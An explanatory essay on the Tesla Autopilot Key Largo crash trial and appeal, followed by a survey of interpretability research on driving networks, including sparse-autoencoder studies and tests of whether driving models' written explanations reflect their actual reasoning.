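Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts that both sides accepted in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Card Sound Road is a mostly unlit two-lane country road. Autopilot would not go faster than 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. This overrode the cruise control but left the automatic steering on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. McGee later agreed that an attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed.

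Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. It displayed a visual alert, which a driver looking at the floor would be unlikely to see.

McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He testified that it was his job, not the car's, to react to a stop sign. But he also testified that he had expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

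Tesla had reason to know that McGee was often inattentive. Autopilot locks a driver out for the rest of a trip if he keeps ignoring its warnings, and it had locked McGee out 23 times in the three months he had owned the car. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not train him or significantly restrict his use of the system.

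### The data Tesla said it did not have

After a crash, a Tesla's computer normally packs its recordings into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Engineers can use the snapshot to make a video showing what the software detected and what commands it gave. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes a long dispute over the snapshot from McGee's car.

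The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and their experts recovered the complete snapshot. They also discovered that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash and that it had been on the company's servers since then.

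The plaintiffs accused Tesla of trying to delete the file and of persuading a police investigator not to request it. They asked Bloom to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. Tesla replied that it had searched its index under the identifiers for the car's computer and the trip, found nothing, and made an honest mistake. Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that the company had deliberately withheld or destroyed anything. She ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent obtaining and analysing the data.

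The plaintiffs might never have seen the snapshot without the car's own computer. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman, who was not involved in the case, said that a Tesla also stores data on a small memory card behind the dashboard. The data is in a proprietary format and is "super painful" to extract. The lawyer Mike Nelson warned that insurers may sell a wrecked car for parts, and in some of his cases the parts ended up all over North America. If that had happened to McGee's car, the only copy left would have been the one Tesla could not find.

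### A list of detected objects is not a reason

The recovered data showed that the software had detected the stop sign, the line on the road in front of it, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. According to the plaintiffs, the radar detected the Tahoe from over 350 feet (107 metres) away. A car travelling at 62 mph needs about 55 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², the limit Uber had set for its software in Tempe. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, testified that braking or an audible warning at the time of detection could have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. The car gave no audible warning of the obstacles, and its emergency brakes never engaged.

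So the software had detected the Tahoe in time. This does not explain why the brakes stayed off, and the two sides gave different reasons.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) attributed the detections to a "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. The emergency braking in use reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but the Tahoe was parked off the road with its side to the car. McGee was also pressing the accelerator.

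Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, believed the car had malfunctioned, because it had detected the obstacles but had not done what the owner's manual described. She could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the relationship between the systems "opaque" because complex algorithms ran them.

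The list of detected objects is compatible with all of these explanations. To choose between them, an investigator would need to know which program received the Tahoe data, whether that program classified the Tahoe as in the car's path, and whether pressing the accelerator prevented braking. The Tempe log covered some of these later steps, so investigators could trace part of that failure to written rules. In Key Largo, the car didn't even record why it switched Autopilot off.

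If Tesla is right, the car did not brake because the company's engineers had decided not to connect the shadow mode to the brakes, rather than because of anything hidden in the weights. Tesla argues that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused dangerous false alarms. An investigator could check this explanation against design documents and ordinary code, even if the network that recognised the Tahoe remained unreadable. She would then have to ask whether the decision was reasonable, which is a more familiar question for a court.

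### What the plaintiffs had to prove

The plaintiffs made four claims. Before the trial, Bloom threw out two of them, defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported. The jury had to decide whether the car had a defective design and whether Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings.

Both claims were for *strict liability*, which does not require carelessness. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla's appeal, explains that strict liability depends on a product's condition when it goes on the market.

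Florida has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff generally has to satisfy at least one. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility test*, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that design. Jurors must consider the technology available when the product was made, so they should not fault a 2019 car for lacking 2025 features. The plaintiff also has to show that the defect was a substantial cause of the injury, though it need not be the only or main cause.

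The plaintiffs alleged three design defects, and Tesla had an answer to each.

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads | The manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla did not block it elsewhere | Only one car in 2019, a Cadillac, had such a block, and it was designed for hands-free driving |
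| Autopilot did not make sure that drivers paid attention | It checked for hands on the wheel, while a camera could have checked where the driver was looking | Only four cars at the time used cameras for this |
| The car did not brake or warn McGee | The software had detected the Tahoe | No car in 2019 could have avoided the crash at that speed with the driver pressing the accelerator |

Tesla's answer about braking is strong, since the plaintiffs never named a car that could have stopped, but it doesn't rebut the other two alleged defects. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, or had required McGee to look up, he might have braked himself. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that fatal crashes since 2016 have repeatedly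 involved the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

The plaintiffs' case was weaker on causation. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out this possibility to get a trial. They had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and an accident can have more than one substantial cause.

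To win their failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiffs had to prove that Tesla had a duty to warn, that its warnings were inadequate, and that better warnings would have prevented the crash. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or already known to the user. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to speed through a stop sign while looking for a phone. It also pointed out that McGee had never read the owner's manual, so better wording in it could not have helped him. The plaintiffs replied that the manual was hard to find on the car's touchscreen and that the warnings during driving did not keep people attentive.

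They also argued that Tesla's publicity had undermined its warnings. In 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the radar would let the car brake for anything dense, even "an alien spaceship". Bloom allowed statements about Autopilot in general because they could help show what an ordinary consumer expected, but McGee said that Musk's claims had not affected his decision to buy the car. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, but even that share could be dangerous if they all stopped watching the road.

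The plaintiffs could win on either claim without explaining how the neural network reached its output. The jurors had to decide whether the car, as Tesla designed and sold it, was unreasonably dangerous. They did not need to know anything about the network's weights to conclude that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on a dark country road. For the same reason, the case went to trial despite Cummings's uncertainty about the brakes.

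### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury valued the harm at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo. Tesla had to pay only its share:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The plaintiffs had already settled with McGee. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing the total to about $243 million.

Under Florida law, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The jurors therefore had to consider what people at Tesla had known and done, which strict liability alone would not have required. The plaintiffs used earlier crashes involving inattentive drivers to show that Tesla knew of the problem. Such knowledge is close to the general foresight that many philosophers consider enough for blame, and it too can be proved without looking inside the network.

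The Washington Legal Foundation points out that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability, but the size of the award suggests that the jurors strongly disapproved of the company's conduct. Koopman said, in what he called a "hot take", that a jury awards punitive damages only when it is really convinced that something bad was going on.

### Tesla's appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal court that hears appeals from Florida.

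Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. His hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds and his foot was on the accelerator, so in Tesla's view he was driving the car himself. In its motion after the trial, Tesla argued that no manufacturer can insure the world against reckless drivers.

Tesla also argued that the trial was unfair, partly because the plaintiffs kept accusing it of a cover-up. Bloom had already found no deliberate concealment. During the trial, she ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed the company knew about the defects. Cummings later told reporters that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. Tesla's objection has some merit, because a search for files years after the crash is weak evidence of whether the car was dangerous when Tesla sold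 it.

Business groups warn that the verdict expands product liability. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding several others, and that the company could have limited its liability by offering no driver assistance. The brief calls this an "innovation tax". Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* that a trade association of manufacturers made a similar argument in August.

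The Chamber is right that a company could follow the common practice of 2019 and still lose a case like this one. But Autopilot takes over part of the driving, which gives drivers a reason to relax that they don't have in an ordinary car. Years after the crash, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive. It is reasonable to expect a manufacturer that creates this temptation to guard against it, although how much protection was reasonable in 2019 is harder to say.

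Tesla could also lose on liability and still pay much less. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The Chamber applies this limit to Tesla's share, for a maximum of $127.71 million. Bloom started from the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Washington Legal Foundation wants the court to remove the punitive damages entirely, because a Florida appeals court rejected them in another Autopilot case in 2025.

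In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In the latest reported filing, Tesla again asked the court to throw out the verdict and blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still undecided when that filing was reported on 9 November.

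### If no one had been driving

Tesla's 33% share of the fault depended on comparing the company with a driver who was speeding and not looking at the road, so it isn't a guide to what a jury would decide about a driverless car. If a robotaxi had hit the Tahoe, a passenger looking for a phone would have done nothing wrong, and the jury would have had to divide the fault among the companies that built and ran the car.

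The arguments would change as well. No one could argue that the car failed to keep its driver attentive or to warn him of its limits. The choice of roads would still matter, and the company would have made that choice. But the main question would probably be why the car did not stop, which the Key Largo jury did not have to answer.

The consumer-expectation test might then favour the plaintiff, because most people would surely expect a driverless car to stop at a stop sign, whereas Tesla could argue that nobody expects a driver-assistance system to brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator. The risk-utility test could be harder to satisfy, because the plaintiff would have to propose a better design and show that it would have helped. For a trained network, the better design might involve an extra sensor, more training examples or a separate emergency brake. She could test it without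 reading the weights by running the crash recording through the changed system, much as Uber did with later software after the Tempe crash.

But she would need the recording and probably the company's software. In Key Largo, the driver admitted within minutes that he had not been looking. After a driverless crash, there may be no such witness, and the defendant may be the company that has most of the evidence.

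## Looking inside networks that drive from camera to trajectory

An end-to-end network may not leave an investigator a log like the one from Tempe, with its labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". If she has the recording and the weights, she can rerun the decision, but she will find only activations between the camera and the planned path. Researchers have tried for about ten years to work out what the activations in driving networks represent. Early methods marked the parts of the camera image that mattered most. Newer ones split the activations into features that people can try to name, and in the second half of 2026 two groups published results for networks that plan a car's path.

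### PilotNet's heat maps

One of the best-known early driving networks came from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a human driver's steering from images taken at the same moment by the car's front camera. The network, which NVIDIA later called PilotNet, steered but did not brake. It had about 250,000 weights and learned from about 72 hours of driving. No one had labelled roads or lane markings in the images, yet some units in the network's early layers responded to the edges of the road.

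A year later, the team published a method for showing which parts of an image affected the steering. It averages the activations in each layer into one rough picture. Starting from the deepest layer, it enlarges that picture, multiplies it by the picture from the layer below, and repeats this until it reaches the camera image. The resulting heat map is bright wherever activity was high in every layer. For PilotNet, the bright areas included lane markings, the edges of parked cars and bushes beside the road.

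The researchers tested the map by shifting sideways only the parts of the image that were bright on the map. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. So the steering did depend on pixels that the map highlighted.

A heat map still doesn't show the reason for a network's decision. If a car fails to brake for a cyclist and the map is bright where she was, the network may have represented her as a cyclist who would stay in her lane, treated her as a lamp post, or responded to the lane marking under her wheels. These are different mistakes, possibly made by different engineers, and the same map is consistent with all of them. The list of detected objects in the Key Largo case left the same kind of uncertainty.

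Heat maps can also mislead about what influenced the network's output. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that a map can hardly show a response to the weather or the light, since these affect the whole image. It also can't show that the network relied on the car's own speed, which isn't in the image. In one network they studied, the centre of the image tended to be bright merely because of how the layers were built.

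Two other methods look further inside the network but have similar limits. An attention map shows which parts of the input the network takes information from, but not what that information is. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a hidden layer's activations, for example to detect whether a cyclist is present. Sawant and Krejčí note that a successful probe shows that the layer contains this information, but not whether the network uses it.

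### Three features in two units

It would be easier to explain a decision if every unit stood for one thing. Many researchers have thought this impossible because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. The smallest example needs two units and three features, say a red light, a pedestrian and a wet road. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

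red light = (1, 0)
pedestrian = (−0.5, 0.87)
wet road = (−0.5, −0.87)

For each feature, the first number is the activation of unit 1 and the second is the activation of unit 2. If several features are present, their activations add up. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each unit's activation by that feature's number for the unit and adds the two results.

When only a red light is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading is 1 for the red light and −0.5 for both the pedestrian and the wet road. If the later layer replaces negative readings with zero, as many networks do, the readings become 1, 0 and 0, so two units have represented all three features without error.

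The readings are wrong when more than one feature is present. A red light and a pedestrian together give activations of (0.5, 0.87), and each feature has a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. If the car brakes when either reading is above 0.6, it will brake for a red light or a pedestrian alone, but not for a pedestrian crossing at a red light. With all three features present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), the same as on a dry, empty road.

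Real layers have hundreds of units or more, so they have room for many directions that are nearly at right angles and interfere much less. Superposition also does little harm as long as most features are absent most of the time. But the readings are least reliable when several unusual things occur at once, which may well be the case in a crash.

Each of the three directions in this example represents one thing (a red light, a pedestrian or a wet road), which is why researchers look for such directions in real networks. Neither unit can be labelled so simply. Unit 1, for example, has a value of 1 for a red light and −0.5 for both a pedestrian and a wet road.

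### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns directions from a large number of recorded activations. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features and then tries to rebuild the original from that sum. In the version that both driving studies used, the steps are

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k))

x̂ = W_dec z

where x is the list of activations. The table of weights W_enc gives every feature a reading, as in the example with two units. TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative ones to zero. The result, z, is a list of feature strengths that is mostly zeros. W_dec contains one direction for each feature, and adding these directions in proportion to z gives the reconstruction x̂.

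Training adjusts both tables to make the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² small on average. An extra term revives features that have stopped responding. The limit k forces the autoencoder to describe each moment with few features, which researchers hope will match separate things in the world.

The equations don't include names for the features, so someone has to look at the scenes in which a feature is strongest and guess what they have in common. The guess may be wrong. A feature that is strong in 50 pictures of stop signs might respond to the sign, to the colour red or to the junction behind it.

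### The Purdue study

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) at Purdue University applied this method to their own driving network in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. The network receives one image from a front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It combines these inputs into a list of 384 activations, which it uses to propose 50 trajectories for the next five seconds. The last part of the network estimates how far each trajectory is from the one a human driver took, and the network picks the trajectory with the lowest estimate.

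The researchers trained the Purdue network on 250,000 samples from a public collection of Waymo recordings weighted towards rare situations such as roadworks. On the validation recordings, its chosen trajectory was on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's. Three similar networks averaged 1.48 to 1.50 metres, so the Purdue network is reasonable to study, though it has only planned paths for recordings.

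The autoencoder had 384 features, of which at most 24 could be active at once. It had no more features than the layer had units, so if the layer represented more features than it had units, the autoencoder could not have separated them all. The researchers set aside features that were active in fewer than 0.5% or more than half of the 106,360 validation scenes, then linked the remaining features that tended to be active in the same scenes. This produced four clusters. The last two columns of the table compare each cluster's 50 strongest scenes with the average scene, in standard deviations.

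| Features in the cluster | Typical scene | Speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Driving straight, stopped or slow | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| 36 | Turning left, slow | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| 34 | Driving straight, fast | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| 27 | Turning right, slow | −1.04 | +1.12 |

A different clustering method gave 94.3% of the features the same labels. But the four clusters contain only 161 of the 384 features, and the number of clusters depends on how strong a link must be to count. A looser threshold merged nearly all the features into one cluster, and a stricter one produced six.

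The strongest cluster in a scene correctly identified the route instruction 98.3% of the time. Because the instruction is one of the network's inputs, this result shows that the autoencoder preserved information the researchers had supplied, but it is little evidence of what the network had learned about roads. The clusters were right for 99.8% of straight scenes, 92.9% of left turns and 86.4% of right turns. Together with the overall figure, these rates imply that between 78% and 89% of scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would also have been right that often.

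Gagvani and colleagues therefore tested how much the features depended on the camera. They ran 9,000 images through the network, each with all three route instructions and two past motions, standing still and driving at about 6 metres per second. They calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input. The image alone explained 14.3%. Another 18.5% came from the image in combination with the route or the past motion, as when a feature responds to a junction only if the car is about to turn. The remaining two-thirds did not depend on the image.

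This doesn't mean the network mostly ignored the road. The test paired images with motions that didn't belong to them, such as a motorway scene with the motion of a car that had been standing still, so the shares might differ in ordinary driving. A feature for pedestrians could also vary little overall because pedestrians are rare, yet still determine whether the car stops. But an investigator who found a strong feature would have to check that it reflected what was in front of the car and not just the car's speed.

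For a more direct test, the researchers edited the images and kept the other inputs fixed. A language model that can process images proposed a suitable change for each scene, and an image generator made it. This produced 615 edited scenes, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one scene, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop, and a handful of features also changed by a large amount.

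In one of the failed edits, the generator placed a stop sign oddly and deleted several parked cars. The researchers also list as a failure a scene in which they added a clearly visible stop sign and the planned path became only slightly shorter. That result is disappointing for an experiment on features, but an investigator would want to find it because it suggests that the network may drive past some stop signs.

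Finally, the researchers strengthened one feature at a time and reran the last part of the network. Some features had consistent effects. Strengthening feature 137, for example, increased braking in all 64 scenes tested. The researchers then checked whether features that responded to a red light, a new stop sign or a new pedestrian also made the car brake when strengthened. The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edited scene and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explained only about 3% of the variation in the effect.

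The researchers could find out what a feature did by changing it, but could hardly have guessed its effect from what it responded to. The results were even worse for curves, where features that normally accompanied sharper curves made the path curve more sharply in only 40.3% of cases. An investigator who saw that a "stop sign" feature was active before a crash could not assume that it was helping to stop the car.

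The features were useful for improving the network. A small add-on that used them to correct the choice of trajectory reduced the average error by 3.44%, compared with 2.74% for an add-on that used the original activations. This is evidence that the features contain useful information, but it doesn't show that anyone understands them. Most of the individual features still have no names, although the four clusters do.

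### A "car ahead" feature and the traffic-light score

Motzkus, who works for the German car-parts maker AUMOVIO, and Bernhard studied two existing research networks, GTRS and iPad, which also choose among candidate trajectories. GTRS scores every candidate separately on criteria such as progress, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. This makes it easier to explain than a network with one overall score, because a researcher can ask which features affected the traffic-light score.

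They placed an autoencoder just before the scoring and tried twelve versions of it. Versions with more features generally let GTRS drive better, but they spread simple facts such as the car's speed over several features and seemed more likely to memorise particular recordings. They settled on a version with 256 features, up to 64 of them active. Its reconstructions captured 99.5% of the variation in the activations, but the missing 0.5% evidently mattered to the driving, because GTRS's overall driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.496 when it ran on the reconstructions.

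The method can give a fairly detailed account of a single decision. In one scene, two of the most important features responded to the car ahead, one in each of two successive images. Another feature responded to yellow road markings at left turns. It was very active because the scene contained such markings, but it counted against the straight path the network chose. The researchers could therefore separate what the network had detected from how it used that information, which neither a heat map nor a list of detected objects can do.

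Motzkus and Bernhard also found influences that no engineer would have chosen. Several features responded to a car ahead, and one of them, number 58, affected the traffic-light score. They think the network learned this because, in the recordings, a car close in front often meant a junction or traffic light was nearby. The association is useful in most traffic. On an empty road at night, it might leave the network with weaker evidence of a red light, though they didn't test this.

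The other network, iPad, had a simpler flaw. The researchers removed the image from its rear camera and saw no change in the features. They found no sign that the camera influenced the network's decisions. This would matter to a company that had promised its customers an all-round view, and the researchers could discover it without naming any features.

The researchers chose three features that had a bad influence on several scores, set those features to zero and measured the driving again on NAVSIM, a test that uses recorded drives.

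| Score (higher is better) | With all features | Without the three features |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions that are the car's fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The new overall score was also better than the 0.524 of the original network without an autoencoder. The car became more cautious and made less progress. The researchers picked the three features for their effects, without establishing what any of them represented, so they repaired part of the network's behaviour but could not say what had been wrong with it. That might satisfy an engineer, but it would not tell a family why the car left the road.

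Motzkus and Bernhard acknowledge that a complete dictionary of the features is not feasible. They also describe a difficulty with methods that trace a decision to active features, which work best when something is present. But several of GTRS's scores are high when there is no evidence of a violation. The traffic-light score, for example, is at its maximum if there is no traffic light. This difficulty matters especially after a crash, because an investigator often has to explain why a car did *not* brake, and the answer may be that a feature stayed low.

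GTRS, iPad and the Purdue network are research models, and no company has published a comparable study of the network in its robotaxis. Repeating both analyses on untrained copies of the networks would also help, because autoencoders can find tidy-looking features even in a network with random weights. Neat clusters alone are therefore weak evidence that training produced them.

### Are single units readable after all?

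Both driving studies assume that single units are too tangled to read. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this is mostly untrue. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, and had earlier helped to establish the view he now rejects.

His best-known example is a unit in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the unit also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. If he studied unit 1 of the three-unit braking network, he would presumably look harder for what pedestrians, lorries and plastic bags have in common.

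Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units in a large language model have one main job, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on how weak an activation he counts and what he regards as a single job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* compares results on an older model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of that model's units in 2023, and he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500. Better tools explain part of the increase, but he also applied a different standard.

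Research on language models has reached related conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described with as few single units as autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each unit adds to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what activates it. One unit adds "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the Bible (the author of the fourth Gospel), so its effect is the same even though the questions look unrelated. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

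Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that some of the examples still look mixed. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete description, since a unit that detects pointed objects may do something else when another unit is also active. The second objection is more serious for a crash, because even if 97% of the units had clear names, the cause might lie in the other 3% or in an unusual combination of units.

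It's also unclear how far the findings apply to cars, because they come from language models and image classifiers. The two driving studies examined a different place in the network, the activations it passes to its final stages, and did not test whether the units inside the layers were readable on their own. If they are, future researchers could skip the autoencoder and the errors it introduces.

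According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, it was clear by 2024 or 2025 that methods that had worked on artificially simple networks failed on real language models, and researchers gave up hope of finding one technique that would explain everything about them.

Even if someone could name what nearly every unit represents, they might still not know how millions of units together produce a decision. But an investigator only needs to explain why one car did not stop, not how the whole network works.

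### What an investigator could find out about one crash

Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and hits a cyclist. A court gives an investigator the recording, the weights and an autoencoder for the network. She has read that a "car ahead" feature can affect a traffic-light score, so she replays the last few seconds before the crash, changing one thing at a time. The results below are invented.

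| Replay | Does the planned path stop at the light? |
|---|---|
| No change | No |
| Autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the activations | No |
| "Red light" feature doubled | Yes |
| Another car edited into the next lane, waiting at the light | Yes |

The second replay checks whether the autoencoder preserved the cause of the failure. If the path had stopped at the light in that replay, the cause would have been in the part of the activations that the autoencoder lost, and its features could not have explained the crash. The third shows that the "red light" feature could have stopped the car but was too weak. The fourth suggests that the network relies partly on other cars to respond to a red light. The investigator adds the car in the next lane because the path would stop for a car in the same lane anyway, to avoid a collision.

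She now has an explanation that a juror could follow and that she can test further. If the network also fails at other red lights when no cars are waiting, it has a general weakness that the company could have found by testing empty junctions. After *Driving the Wrong Way*, the company could hardly claim that nobody could have imagined such a weakness. If the network stops at all the other lights, the cause was more likely something unusual about this light or this evening, and the company has a better excuse. Without the features, she might have tried hundreds of edits before thinking to add a car in the next lane.

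The company's lawyers could reasonably question her results. Doubling a feature may produce activations that never occur in normal driving, so the car's response might prove little. The image generator may have changed something besides the added car. The lawyers could also hire their own expert, whose autoencoder might find different features. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same language model in this way reported different results, and features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague.

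The two experts should still agree on what the car does with an edited image, because anyone with the network can repeat the replay without naming a feature. The edited replays are therefore her best evidence, and the features mainly help her choose which edits to try. She should also film a real car waiting at the same junction, in case the generator introduced an error.

All this requires access to the network. The researchers in both studies had the weights on their own computers, but an investigator would have to get them from the company, along with software that can run them. In the Key Largo case, the plaintiffs needed more than a year to get the crash data alone.

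## Driving models that explain themselves in words

Some newer driving networks generate a sentence before they plan a path, such as "Slow down because the cyclist ahead is moving into our lane." If that sentence gave the real reason for the path, an investigator could read it in the log after a crash. Several research groups tested in 2026 whether such sentences give the real reason. Their results differ from model to model, and even in the most favourable ones the sentence is weaker evidence than it looks.

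### A sentence, then a path

A driving vision-language-action model takes camera images and produces both written reasoning and a trajectory. The best-studied examples are NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which anyone can download. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first of them, which converts the camera images and the car's recent motion into a long list of numbers. A language model continues the list with a short explanation. A second network, the decoder, then takes several steps to turn random numbers into a series of accelerations and curvatures. A formula uses these to calculate the trajectory, which consists of 64 positions over the next 6.4 seconds.

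In symbols, the model works with two probabilities:

P(text, path | images, motion) = P(text | images, motion) × P(path | text, images, motion)

The last factor contains the images as well as the text, so the decoder can use the text, or ignore it and get what it needs from the images. Some other designs connect the text and the path even more loosely. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that some produce both from the same visual features, with no explicit link between them.

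To teach Alpamayo to give reasons, NVIDIA had people and other models label recorded drives. For each clip, the labeller picks at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding or changing lanes. The labeller then adds only causes that were visible before the decision and influenced it, such as a red light. Sunny weather usually doesn't qualify.

The result looks like the symbolic reading that rule extraction failed to produce for camera networks. It names things on the road, states a decision and connects them with "because". In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) argue that engineers who certify a car can question and audit such a model in ways they can't with a black box. Both work at NVIDIA, which makes similar claims for its current model, the 34-billion-weight Alpamayo 2 Super. According to NVIDIA, the model's sentences help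 developers work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action.

The sentence a driving model writes to explain itself is one of the network's outputs, not a description of the network like an extracted rule. The people who labelled the training data explained why a recorded car acted as it did, so a model could learn to write like them and to drive like the recorded drivers without either skill depending on the other.

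### Changing the reason to see if the path moves

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which states what produced the decision, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Alpamayo-R1's path errors were about 12% smaller on average when Priyadershi and Frtunikj let it generate its explanatory sentence than when they suppressed it. The text therefore seems to help, but this doesn't show that the car slows for the reason stated in the text.

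To find that out, someone has to change the reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used roughly this procedure:

1. Run the model on a recorded scene and save its sentence and its path.
2. Put the same sentence back in, to check that the method works.
3. Put in a paraphrase and measure how far the path moves from the saved one.
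4. Put in a sentence with a different decision, or meaningless filler, or nothing, and measure again.
5. Subtract the movement that the paraphrase caused.
6. Black out the cameras and measure how far the path moves then, as a yardstick.

The paraphrase matters because a network may react to any change of wording. Suppose a paraphrase moves the path by 0.2 metres on average, and a sentence stating the opposite decision moves it by 0.8 metres. The change of meaning then accounts for 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 metres. If blacking out the cameras moves the path by 3 metres, changing the meaning of the words has a fifth of the effect of removing the images.

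In the other half of the test, the researchers change the scene. If the sentence gives a stopped lorry as the reason for moving right, they erase the lorry from the images and have the model generate a new sentence and a new path. If the lorry was the reason, both should change, and the new path should fit the new sentence.

### Thirteen models and one green light

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asks a simpler question, whether driving models can tell what matters in a scene. The researchers sorted the visible objects in recorded street scenes by their effect on the car. When a car drives through a green light, the light is one cause of its behaviour. A pedestrian waiting at the crossing has no effect yet, but would if they stepped out. A van parked well away from the car's path has no effect. The researchers used these labels to produce 7,285 questions, such as whether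 the car would still have driven on if the light had been red.

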